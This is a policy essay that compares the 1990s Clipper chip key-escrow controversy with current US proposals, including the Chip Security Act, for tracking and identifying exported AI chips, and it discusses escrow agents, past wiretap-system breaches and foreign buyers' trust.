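When NIST consulted the public in 1993, ten industry organisations and 199 individuals worried that the escrow system might infringe people's rights, and some of them said that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. These numbers partly reflect organising by EFF, which had collected 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals. By the time NIST published its reply, the Attorney General had chosen it as one of the escrow agents. NIST replied that choosing the agents was the Attorney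 General's job and that the standard's technical benefits did not depend on who they were.

Some critics wanted a third escrow agent from outside the executive branch, and others wanted users to choose their own agents. Silvio Micali, the inventor of the fair cryptosystem, had suggested giving the keys to judges. Some lawyers doubted that the Constitution allowed this, because guarding keys is executive work and most keys would never come up in a court case. But a specialist at the Congressional Research Service concluded in March 1994 that a court could almost certainly hold one of the two key components.

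Private custodians would have been harder for a president to command, but their employees could take bribes too. The government would also have needed a master list of which company held each chip's key. But spreading the keys among many companies would have limited the damage from any one theft.

The government made some concessions to its critics. By June 1994 the Vice President had asked for a review of other possible escrow agents, according to Oldehoeft, and NIST told the Senate that officials were considering organisations outside the Cabinet departments. At NIST's workshop that month, Tandem/Atalla, which supplied security equipment to banks, said that commercial banks would not accept government control of escrow. *Key Escrow*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, says the administration came to believe that government custody had caused much of the criticism. The administration's later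 proposals gave the keys to government-approved private "trusted third parties".

NIST drafted rules for these private agents in December 1995, and the National Research Council reprints them. They required procedures in which no one person's failure could expose a key, a log of every request, and an insurance policy. Agents also had to keep at least two copies of every key in separate places and respond quickly in emergencies, and the FBI wanted that to mean within hours. Each rule is sensible, but the rules on copies and emergencies make the keys harder to secure. A second copy preserves police access if a fire destroys the first, but it also gives a thief another place to steal the key from. Responding quickly in emergencies requires that someone be able to reach the keys even in the middle of the night.

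The Council warned that if escrow spread to computer networks, a breach at an escrow agent could be catastrophic. It doubted that agents should have to pay for the whole loss, and cited the law that limits the liability of nuclear power plants as one way a government can share such a risk.

Having courts or companies hold the keys would therefore have been a good way to address the fear that a government would misuse its own keys, but a much weaker protection against theft, since a private firm's vault is not obviously safer than the Treasury's.

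### Break-ins at access systems in wide use

Clipper provides almost no evidence about key theft. Blaze recalled in 2011 that AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the chip. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone security devices, according to the National Research Council, and only some of the models contained a Clipper chip. Nobody is known to have stolen or abused Clipper's keys, but so few were in use that this means little, and widely used systems are a better test.

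In the Greek case, intruders on Vodafone's mobile network tapped more than a hundred phones from about August 2004 until March 2005. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, several of his ministers and the mayor of Athens. The network's Ericsson switches came with functions for police wiretaps, which the intruders turned on with hidden software. Vodafone had not bought the companion system that manages and records wiretaps, so there was no record that could have exposed them. Engineers found the software only because some customers' text messages had failed to arrive. Nobody has publicly proved who was responsible.

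In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and government agencies used to encrypt traffic between their offices. The firewalls relied on Dual EC, a random-number generator that the NSA had helped to design. Whoever picks one of Dual EC's fixed numbers can keep a matching secret that makes the generator's output predictable. Many cryptographers believe the NSA intended this, although the agency has never confirmed it. Juniper had picked its own fixed number, but in 2012 an intruder replaced it with another. For more than three years, anyone who knew the new number's secret could decrypt traffic they had recorded from affected firewalls. There is no public list of the victims.

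The intruder at Juniper altered the firewalls' encryption to work with a key they already had, so they did not need to steal one. The firewalls went on working normally.

The most recent and largest case is the breach of American telephone carriers by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. The FBI had been investigating the group since the late spring or early summer of 2024, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The hackers reached at least nine carriers over about two years and got into the systems that carriers use to answer court orders for wiretaps, according to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The FBI said they had stolen call logs and a limited number of private communications, and had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests. Most of the people whose records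 they took were thought to be in the Washington area, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024).

The intrusions may not be over. In August 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2025), with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were maintaining long-term access to networks around the world. The warning was based on investigations up to that July, and the activity it describes overlaps with Salt Typhoon's. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said that Salt Typhoon was still a broad threat to American companies and government, according to CyberScoop.

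### How far the evidence goes

Telephone companies in many countries have equipment for lawful wiretaps, but nobody publishes a count of those that have kept intruders out, so these three failures can't be used to estimate how likely another one is. There have probably also been break-ins that nobody has found, since the Greek operation was discovered by accident and the intruders at Juniper and the American carriers went unnoticed for years.

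Only part of the damage in these cases came from lawful access. An FBI official told reporters that wiretap systems were only one of Salt Typhoon's several targets. Carriers keep call logs to run their businesses, so a hacker could have stolen those even from a carrier that had never helped the police. The Greek case most clearly shows intruders using a feature that existed for wiretaps. Juniper's case is the least clear, because nobody has shown that Dual EC was meant to give a government access.

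The intruders in the Greek case broke into switches that had to stay connected to a working network, whereas the authority's private key could be kept offline. The chips would also be less useful to an intruder than the switches were. Each switch contained everything needed to tap a call, but a chip would contain only the authority's public key, which can encrypt a serial number but can't decrypt one.

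All three cases concern conversations, data traffic or call records, not the identities of chips. Call records are the closest match, because they show who contacted whom but not what they said. Salt Typhoon's interest in them suggests that a capable intelligence service would also want to know who was running which chips.

The copied court-order information is also dangerous because a spy agency that knows whose phones the FBI is tapping can work out which of its agents have been discovered. An opening authority would have a similar list, showing which chips investigators had asked about, and a smuggler who saw it would know which shipments to abandon. Auditors need that list to catch improper openings, so the authority has to keep it and guard both the list and the key.

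### The comparison with certificate and signing keys

Defenders of lawful access reply that people already depend on a few very valuable keys. Certificate authorities are companies that vouch for websites by signing their certificates, and a thief with an authority's key could impersonate a bank. Phone makers sign software updates with keys that a thief could use to put spyware on a billion phones. Yet people bank online and update their phones every day without trouble.

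The key at the top of the internet's domain name system is perhaps the best example. Its guardians normally use it four times a year, in a ceremony that anyone can watch online. The key stays in special hardware inside a safe, and at least three of seven volunteers from around the world must help unlock it. The system has worked since 2010, and nobody is known to have stolen the key. An opening authority could copy most of these arrangements, including the rule that several people from different countries must help unlock the key.

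The wider record is good but not perfect. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates that somebody used to spy on Iranian users of Google. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of American officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, whose department enforces the export controls on AI chips. A government review board reported the following year that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

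Critics of lawful access reply that certificate and signing keys don't have to be used for police requests, a point Matthew Green made about Ray Ozzie's design for unlocking phones. American judges authorised nearly nine wiretaps a day in 2019. A key used for even those requests could hardly be kept in a safe and taken out only for quarterly key ceremonies.

Frequent use is only part of the problem. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, signs millions of certificates a day with keys that are always in use. It can do this because a computer can check whether the person asking for a certificate controls the website. People have to judge whether a police request is honest or a court order genuine, because no computer can, and others can deceive or bribe them. Let's Encrypt can also replace the keys it uses every day, because it certifies them with a more important key that it keeps offline.

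An authority tracing smuggled AI chips would fall between these examples. If it handled requests in one weekly batch, it would use its key 52 times a year, so the key could be kept in a safe and used only with several key holders and outside witnesses present. Officials would still have to judge each request, but they would have days to do it. Checking every chip continuously would require using the key too often for these precautions.

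Theft of an opening key is also harder to detect than theft of a signing key, even if the opening key is rarely used. To profit from a stolen signing key, a thief has to show somebody a forgery, and the victim may notice. An Iranian user noticed a false Google certificate in 2011, and browser makers soon stopped trusting its issuer, DigiNotar. A thief with an opening key can decrypt recorded replies in private. The authority might never learn of the theft, and replacing the key would protect only replies sent afterwards.

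### What a stolen opening key would reveal

A thief who steals the opening key also needs replies to open, and would have to get them from a verifier or record them as they cross a network. Suppose 10,000 chips each report once a month for five years, and the verifier keeps all 600,000 replies so that the authority can open any of them later. A thief who copies the replies and then steals the key can read the serial number in every one.

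Replies usually come with a date and a network address. The thief might see that 3,000 chips first replied from a data centre in Malaysia, and that 400 of them were replying from somewhere else eight months later. This would reveal the size of the cluster, when it grew and where some of the chips went. The location would be only as accurate as the network address, which an owner can disguise, but it would be much more accurate if the chips were also undergoing location checks.

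To learn who owned the chips, the thief would need to match the serial numbers to names. The government's registry would identify the owner of every chip. A stolen invoice might identify the owner of a few hundred, and the rest of the cluster would probably belong to the same company. A system for tracing smuggled chips needs a record of owners. Clipper was safer in this respect because its escrow agents kept a list of chip numbers but no record of who owned them, as Kammer told Congress.

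A thief with only the opening key could not read the owner's data or copy an AI model. They also couldn't sign reports in a chip's name or switch a chip off, provided the designers had kept those powers separate. Learning where the chips are might do little harm to a cloud company that already advertises its data centres, but it would be much worse for an army or a secretive laboratory. The harm would last, because a data centre is likely to be in the same place five years later.

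The authority could limit the damage by changing its key every year and destroying the old one. In the example, a thief who stole the current key could then open at most 120,000 of the 600,000 replies. The chips would have to accept a new public key each year, which would give an intruder the chance to substitute their own, as happened at Juniper. The verifiers would have some protection that Juniper's customers lacked, because they check each reply against the authority's published key and would reject one sealed with a different key.

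Destroying old keys would also limit the authority's own investigations. If it discovered a smuggling ring after three years, it could no longer identify the chips behind the ring's early reports.

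## Can a legal mandate succeed where Clipper failed at home?

An authority can identify only the chips that have an identifier, and very few telephones ever had a Clipper chip. No law required anyone to buy one. The government tried to create demand through its own purchases and its control over exports, but failed. Supporters of controls on AI chips want to use a legal requirement, which Clipper never had.

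### AT&T's change of cipher

AT&T, Clipper's first big customer, had planned to use a different cipher. In 1992 it announced the TSD-3600D, a telephone encryption device that used DES, the standard federal cipher, and left no keys with the government. Officials worried that criminals would buy it to defeat wiretaps. According to Blaze, the NSA hurriedly drew up plans for a replacement with escrowed keys, and the government persuaded AT&T to switch. When the White House announced Clipper in April 1993, AT&T announced a Clipper version, the TSD-3600E. AT&T recalled the DES version, which soon disappeared from the market.

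In return, the government agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. NIST confirmed that some of the money for escrow equipment would come from a Justice Department fund of confiscated assets. The Justice Department reportedly ordered about 9,000 devices. If that is right, it accounted for more than half of the 10,000 to 15,000 devices, of all models, that AT&T had sold by early 1996.

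The chip cost about $15, so AT&T's device would have been expensive with any cipher. AT&T had withdrawn the version of the device without escrow, so the sales figures can't show how many customers Clipper drove away.

The other incentive was export licences. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but the law treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. According to Blaze, the government made clear that it would not license encryption it couldn't break. Clipper was the exception, a strong cipher that companies would be free to export. A manufacturer that wanted to sell one product everywhere therefore had to choose between weak encryption and escrow.

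Even federal agencies were not required to use Clipper. The 1994 standard let them specify escrowed equipment without getting a waiver from the rule requiring DES. NIST expected agencies to adopt it gradually, as they replaced old equipment.

### Opposition in numbers

Nearly all of the 298 comments that NIST received from industry organisations and individuals in 1993 opposed the standard. EFF had collected most of them, and over 80 per cent repeated its points, so the individual comments are a poor guide to what the public thought. The comments from the 22 industry organisations are more informative and show different priorities.

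| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| The government had not announced the details of the escrow system | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| It was too early to adopt a standard | 8 | 181 |
| The standard might lead to a ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| The standard did not meet any need that users had | 4 | 17 |
| Criminals were unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

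Most of the industry organisations objected to secrecy, which the government could have reduced by publishing more. Among individuals, 200 feared a ban, making this almost as common as any other complaint. NIST replied that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose new laws to limit encryption, whereas a legal mandate would have confirmed the fear of a ban.

In a March 1994 *Time*/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans, 80 per cent opposed Clipper after hearing a description of it. Two-thirds thought the privacy of telephone calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps. Many respondents were probably hearing about the chip for the first time, so the wording of the questions may have affected their answers, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large majority.

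Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, collected about 47,000 signatures on an electronic petition against the chip. The signers were self-selected and had internet access, which few people had in 1994, so they represented the people most likely to buy encryption rather than the general public. The Business Software Alliance, which represented Microsoft and other large software companies, also campaigned, backing a bill by Representative Maria Cantwell to loosen the export rules. The bill would have removed companies' main reason to choose escrow.

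The most authoritative rejection came in May 1996, in a report on cryptography policy that Congress had requested from the National Research Council. The sixteen-member committee included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA, and thirteen members were cleared for secret briefings. The committee concluded that people could debate the policy adequately without classified information, although officials had often implied that critics would change their minds if they knew what the government knew. It also concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the drawbacks.

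The National Research Council's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, recommended that no law bar anyone from making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States, and that products using DES be easier to export. The committee thought the government should try escrow for its own communications first, and that promoting it aggressively to everyone else was premature.

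### The retreat through key recovery

The administration had begun to make concessions two years earlier. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Cantwell that the government would look for a voluntary escrow system for computer networks that needed no secret cipher and that companies could build in software and export. Clipper remained the standard for telephones.

For the next few years the government offered companies easier exports in exchange for access to keys. In 1995 it proposed allowing exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved agent held a copy of the key. Without escrow the usual limit was 40 bits, and students were already breaking keys of that length with university computers. Few companies were interested. In October 1996 Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with "key recovery", as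 officials now called escrow. More companies accepted this offer, but their promises did not mean that customers would want such products.

In 1997 some officials tried to mandate access to encrypted data. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told senators that September that Congress could require key recovery in products sold within the United States. The House Intelligence Committee then approved a bill that would have banned the sale of new encryption products after January 2000 unless they gave the police immediate access to readable data under a court order. Two weeks later the House Commerce Committee rejected a similar proposal by 35 votes to 16, and Congress never enacted either.

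This was the closest the United States came to requiring escrow at home. The episode shows that a mandate was politically difficult even with the FBI's support, but it provides no evidence about how well one would have worked.

The export restrictions soon became harder to defend. In July 1998 EFF used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. That September the government stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery in order to export 56-bit encryption. Rules issued in January 2000 let companies sell encryption of almost any strength to most private customers abroad after a single government review, without providing access to the keys.

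Export licences were a powerful tool while they lasted. They could stop companies from exporting strong encryption without escrow, but they couldn't make anyone buy a product with it. Most companies preferred to sell weak encryption and lobby for looser rules.

### What compulsion would have changed

A mandate in 1994 would have solved one of Clipper's problems by requiring manufacturers to include the chip whether or not customers asked for it. Large-scale production would probably have made the chip cheaper, too. But encryption software would still have been free. In 1995 Phil Zimmermann, who had written the email encryption program PGP, released PGPfone, which encrypted voice calls between two computers with modems. Its users needed no special hardware and didn't leave keys with anyone.

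To remove that competition, Congress would have had to ban the software as well as regulate telephones. Anyone could have copied the software from a foreign server, and the police would have had trouble telling who was using it. The ban might also have been unconstitutional. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that an encryption program's source code was protected speech, although it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

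A mandate might have made some of the secrecy unnecessary. If selling unescrowed telephones had been illegal, the government could have published the Skipjack cipher and relied on the law to stop companies from selling it without escrow. Publication would have answered the complaint of 15 of the 22 industry organisations, though it would also have helped anyone willing to break the law.

Distrust of the government would have been at least as strong under a mandate. People who distrusted the escrow agents could decline to buy a voluntary chip, but under a mandate they would have had to use it or cheat. Blaze's attack on the LEAF was a minor inconvenience to the government while opponents could buy something else. A mandate would have made the flaw much more serious, because many more people would have had a reason to exploit it.

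The flaw probably did less than the other problems to defeat Clipper. The hostile comments of 1993 and the poll of March 1994 came before the *New York Times* reported the flaw that June. But the flaw did give people who already disliked the chip a technical argument that was easy to understand.

A legal mandate would have put the chip in telephones, and it might have let the government be more open about the design. It would not have fixed the LEAF or made people trust the escrow agents. To keep people from using free encryption software instead, the government would have had to restrict what they ran on their own computers.

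### Few designers and no free substitute

Free software is the least important problem for AI chips, since nobody can download a processor. A handful of American companies, led by Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. A regulator therefore has only a few important designers to reach, whereas in the 1990s anyone who could program could supply encryption.

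Export controls on advanced AI chips also already exist, and the government can attach conditions to a licence. Congress would be adding a requirement to a system chip companies already deal with. Clipper's supporters had no comparable system inside the United States.

However, smugglers evade the controls. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that they took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. At those prices, a smuggler with a few hundred chips can afford expert help to defeat any mechanism that the law requires Nvidia to build into them.

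A company can also use substitutes, such as older chips or computing time rented over the internet, though these have drawbacks. A Chinese laboratory that rents a cluster in Malaysia can use the chips without moving them, so a location check would find every chip where it was supposed to be.

A mandate is therefore much more likely to put a feature in most AI chips than it was to put escrow in most telephones. Whether investigators would then learn anything from the feature depends on what the law requires and how well the government enforces it.

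### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, the most advanced proposal for a mandate, would require evidence that chips have not been smuggled, but it would not require an openable identity. Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced it in the House in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) said at the time that it would make companies such as Nvidia add location-checking technology to their chips before exporting them.

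By the following spring, the proposed Chip Security Act gave companies other ways to comply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, as saying that it had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry's comments.

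Under the bill, the Commerce Department would require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. Despite the name, this need not be anything in the chip. The amendment that Huizenga offered to the defence bill in June 2026 lists the main options:

- Auditors visit the approved site periodically and check or count the chips.
- A company confirms periodically that all its chips are accounted for. The company has to be American, an American company's subsidiary, or one that Commerce considers reliable.
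- A trusted server sends signals to the chip and estimates its location from the replies.

Commerce could also accept another method, or a combination of methods, that gave good evidence that a chip had not been diverted. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud provider running its own data centre in Japan might only have to confirm its stock of chips, while a little-known reseller in a country popular with smugglers might also have to accept location signals.

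The second option requires the company to show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. This suits a large cloud provider much better than a company that sells servers and has no control over them afterward.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, as inspections of nuclear sites sometimes are. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound because an owner who knows the date of an audit could borrow chips to replace the missing ones. Auditors would therefore need to check serial numbers and not just count the chips.

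Rehman also compares the deadlines in the committee's text with those in the original bill:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after the Act becomes law | 1 year |
| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce reviews whether stronger mechanisms are needed | 1 year | 2 years |
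| Commerce acts on the review | It must require suitable mechanisms | It may require them, up to 2 years after the review |

If Congress passed the committee's version in December 2026, the first requirements could take effect as late as December 2027 and any stronger ones as late as December 2030, though Commerce could move faster. A year or so is a reasonable time to arrange audits and test software, but AI could change a lot in the four years that stronger requirements might take.

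Huizenga's June amendment is weaker than the committee's text in some respects. The committee's version requires Commerce to make companies report failed checks, but the amendment says only that the final rule "may include" such a requirement. The amendment also ties the first set of mechanisms to the results of a study that Commerce would have to finish within 210 days. Commerce could also waive any requirement if it showed, among other things, that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

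Clipper had no penalties for people who didn't use it, but breaking the mandate would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which a deliberate offender can go to prison for up to 20 years. The duties would apply to companies that design or sell the chips, but not to a manufacturer such as TSMC that only makes other companies' designs.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would also offer an incentive similar to Clipper's. It includes a finding that better security could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. In the 1990s, companies turned down a similar bargain because they could sell weaker encryption instead. AI chip companies could not make that choice if Congress passed the Act, because the mechanism would be compulsory for exports whether or not export controls were relaxed.

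Huizenga's amendment doesn't direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States, so somebody could buy chips from an American reseller and smuggle them out without having to install a security mechanism. A designer might voluntarily put location software in all its chips to avoid maintaining separate versions.

### The clause on kill switches

The Act's supporters rely on one clause to distinguish it from Clipper and from the controls that Nvidia publicly rejected in August 2025. Under that clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause also covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine the chip's security.

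The clause is not a ban, although the CAIS Action Fund calls it one. In Huizenga's version, another clause leaves Commerce's powers under other export laws unchanged. Commerce would still have trouble using the Act to justify a kill switch, because each mechanism must help show whether a chip has been diverted, which a kill switch doesn't do. The clause is therefore better protection than its wording suggests, but Congress could give much firmer protection by barring officials from requiring a kill switch under any export law.

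The group's other arguments against the comparison with Clipper are stronger. Clipper needed new hardware, whereas a location check can use a software update, and the check estimates a chip's position to within about 50 miles without reading any data. The group says companies would keep the location data and report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering to the government. This would be an important difference from a government that kept everyone's keys. But both the committee's text and Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce record every exported chip's location and user. If it did, a government database would hold much of the information that an openable identity is meant to hide.

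### A divided industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, opposed the bill three weeks before the committee's vote. It said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing complex and costly features into law could undermine trust in American chips around the world (SIA, 2026).

The complaint about on-chip mechanisms is weaker against the committee's version, which lets Commerce accept audits or company statements. Trade associations have also objected that many data centres have no internet connection, but the CAIS Action Fund replies that these sites could use audits too. The cost of checking millions of chips and the lack of experience with location checks on that scale are better objections. Engineers have run prototypes on Nvidia's H100, which shows that the method can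 work in a laboratory but not that it will withstand smugglers trying to defeat it.

Representative Bill Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia staff had privately told him the measures were feasible, which contradicts the association. According to Newsroom America, this went further than anything Nvidia had said in public. Foster's recollection is unconfirmed, and he wants the bill to pass. But it fits with Nvidia's decision later that month to make location checks compulsory for some foreign customers, which makes it hard for the company to argue that such checks are infeasible.

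Six companies wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 to support the bill, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that better checks would reassure manufacturers and customers, speed up export approvals and increase sales. Six companies are only part of the industry, but that is more commercial support than Clipper ever had. AT&T, which adopted the Clipper chip, had been promised government orders.

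### What location checks could achieve

The office of Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who sponsors the bill in the Senate, acknowledged in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof" and presented location checks as one more way to catch smugglers.

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared methods of locating chips on accuracy, security, repeatability and whether an outsider could verify the result. They cautiously concluded that the best system would combine signals from trusted servers with physical inspections to follow up anything suspicious. They judged signals alone more reliable than video inspections or inventory software, and expected them to be cheaper than inspectors as the number of chips grew.

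CSET judged the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It expected the system to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thought the method had significant shortcomings that limited its value and had received too little attention. This is at most a qualified endorsement, and it is more useful to a legislator than the trade association's doubts or the CAIS Action Fund's confidence.

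The researchers would let companies choose their own methods at first. Commerce could later require whichever worked best, or leave the choice open. The Act would permit this. They also recommended making one body responsible for knowing where each chip was supposed to be, even after a resale. If each owner had to report only on its own chips, a dishonest reseller could interrupt the series of reports, and nobody else would know which chip to look for. The body could be Commerce's export bureau, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

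CSET would have a government-certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company earns money from every chip it sells, including those that later reach a smuggler, so it has a financial reason not to check closely where they end up. Clipper's escrow agents, by contrast, belonged to the same government as the investigators and had little reason to refuse them.

A failed location check would not prove smuggling, because a chip that stops replying might be broken or behind a new firewall rather than in a smuggler's warehouse. Someone would have to visit the data centre or question the buyer, and the government would then have to be willing to act on the findings. The Commerce Department has reportedly halted an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, which suggests that knowing where chips are does not ensure enforcement.

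### The defence bill and Foster's next proposal

The Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July, senators planned to include the Act in a package of amendments with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which are meant to restrict China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Beijing denounced the plan within days, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

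Legislators were still negotiating in November. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee handles export controls, so this was a significant gain for the bill's supporters. Congress had not yet passed the measures, and their wording could still change.

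Foster told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill. It would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Such a law would give owners a strong reason to keep their chips responding, but it would also let whoever issued the licences disable a chip. Foster and the other sponsors of the current bill have assured chip companies that it requires no kill switch, though the stricter bill could have much the same effect as one.

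## Will foreign buyers trust chips that another government can identify?

Congress can require Nvidia to put an identifier in every chip it exports, but a company in Riyadh or Jakarta can still refuse to buy those chips. Foreign buyers have less reason than Americans to accept the identifier, because the officials who could reveal a chip's identity would work for the US government.

### Clipper's foreign customers

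Clipper was easy to export because, from February 1994, the State Department let companies sell escrowed products to most foreign customers after a single review. But American agencies held all the keys. A French bank with Clipper telephones could have kept its calls secret from everyone except the United States government, and French police with a warrant would have had to ask American officials for help.

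Manufacturers did not think they could sell products with key escrow. *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (1996), a press report, says that the NSA tried to interest them in Clipper, in a software equivalent and in a version with an unclassified cipher, but that they rejected every form of escrow. Foreign governments were not keen either. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) says that European Union ministers issued a declaration in 1997 favouring encryption products shaped by the market and users.

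The policy also hurt American products that had no escrow. In September 1998 a working group of the President's Export Council wrote that the government's emphasis on key recovery had damaged the credibility of American security products. It said foreign customers often heard from their own governments and from local competitors that all American encryption had a back door. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reprints the group's report. The group's parent committee included people from industry, and the report gave no figures for lost sales, so it is better evidence that the rumour was spreading than that it changed what customers bought.

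### Counting the substitutes

Hoffman and colleagues looked at what foreign customers could buy instead and found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES, the ageing American standard. One of the research teams had been buying and downloading foreign products since 1993 and judged them about as good on average as American ones.

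Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that wanted looser export rules, paid for part of this survey. But *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reached a similar conclusion. It found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, including 112 from Germany. Of the foreign products, 44 per cent were free. The foreign total was lower than in 1999, but a buyer needs only one good substitute, and both teams knew they had missed products.

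Some suppliers could even change countries. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted calls and messages, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free disk encryption program, abandoned it the same year, and people in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it under other names.

Schneier and colleagues concluded that anybody who wanted to avoid an American access requirement could easily switch. That conclusion is sound for a determined criminal but weaker for ordinary customers, most of whom may not use a substitute just because one is available. They also noted that American products were the most widely used, and that foreign sellers rarely mentioned the NSA in their advertising, even though Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had revealed the extent of its surveillance less than three years earlier.

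Neither survey says much about AI chips, which have no free substitute.

### Lotus Notes in Sweden

In the 1990s, two systems that gave another government access did sell abroad. The first was the export edition of Lotus Notes, an American program for email and shared documents. Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, wanted to give foreign customers 64-bit keys, but export rules usually allowed only 40 bits. In January 1996, it announced a compromise with the NSA.

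*Lotus Notes* (Kaufman 1996), a paper by one of the program's engineers, explains how it worked. Notes chose a random 64-bit key for each message, encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key supplied by the US government, and attached the result to the message. The government could recover the 24 bits with its private key and find the other 40 by trying every combination. Everyone else had to search all 64 bits, which took about 17 million times as long. If a computer could try every 40-bit key in five seconds, it would need about two years and eight months to try every 64-bit key.

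The receiving program checked that nobody had removed the attached field. It had the message key and the government's public key, so it could recreate the field, compare the two versions, and decrypt the message only if they matched. Kaufman compared the problem to protecting the LEAF in Clipper. This check was better than Clipper's 16-bit checksum because it covered the part the government needed to read. But Notes was only software, so someone who altered the program at both ends could still remove the field.

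Notes is probably the 1990s system closest in structure to an openable identity for AI chips. Every exported copy contained the same public key, and one government held the matching private key, without escrow agents. That private key helped to decrypt messages, but the equivalent key for an AI chip would open a sealed field containing only a serial number.

In November 1997 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported the arrangement. Treese (1997) shared a colleague's translation in *The Swedes discover Lotus Notes has key escrow!* Lotus Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 Swedish users, including all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax officials and staff of the defence department. Neither the defence department's head of data security nor parliament's director had known about the American key. The director said that Sweden should not leave keys to sensitive information with the United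 States or anyone else.

About 60 Swedish companies answered a survey by an employers' organisation and firmly opposed depositing keys in the United States. The security chief of the bearing maker SKF said he could accept control of encryption for a lawful purpose, but that the Americans were acting as if their own agencies had no crooks. The article reports much anger but no cancelled contracts.

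Kaufman was annoyed by the talk of a secret. In a message quoted by Trei (1999) in *more re Encryption Technology Limits Eased*, he pointed out that Lotus had issued a press release in January 1996 and that people kept finding it and presenting it as a revelation. He also said Notes was as secure against the American government as any legally exportable product, and more secure against everyone else. Peter Trei, an engineer at another security company, thought the Swedish government had simply failed to check what it was buying.

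They were right about the facts, but a press release at an American conference was not enough to inform the customer. Swedish officials reacted much as they might have if the feature had been hidden. If a chip maker announced an openable identity only in a technical manual and left resellers to explain it, buyers in other countries could easily have the same experience.

### Crypto AG

The other product was far more successful, and its makers never disclosed the access. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company. The Washington Post's *How the CIA used Crypto AG encryption devices to spy on countries* (2020) drew on internal histories from both agencies.

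The company made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest. The rigged machines used ciphers with weaknesses that the NSA could exploit, rather than a stored key or an obvious back door. These weaknesses sometimes reduced months of codebreaking to seconds. The owners wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that the company could blame on a mistake if anyone found them.

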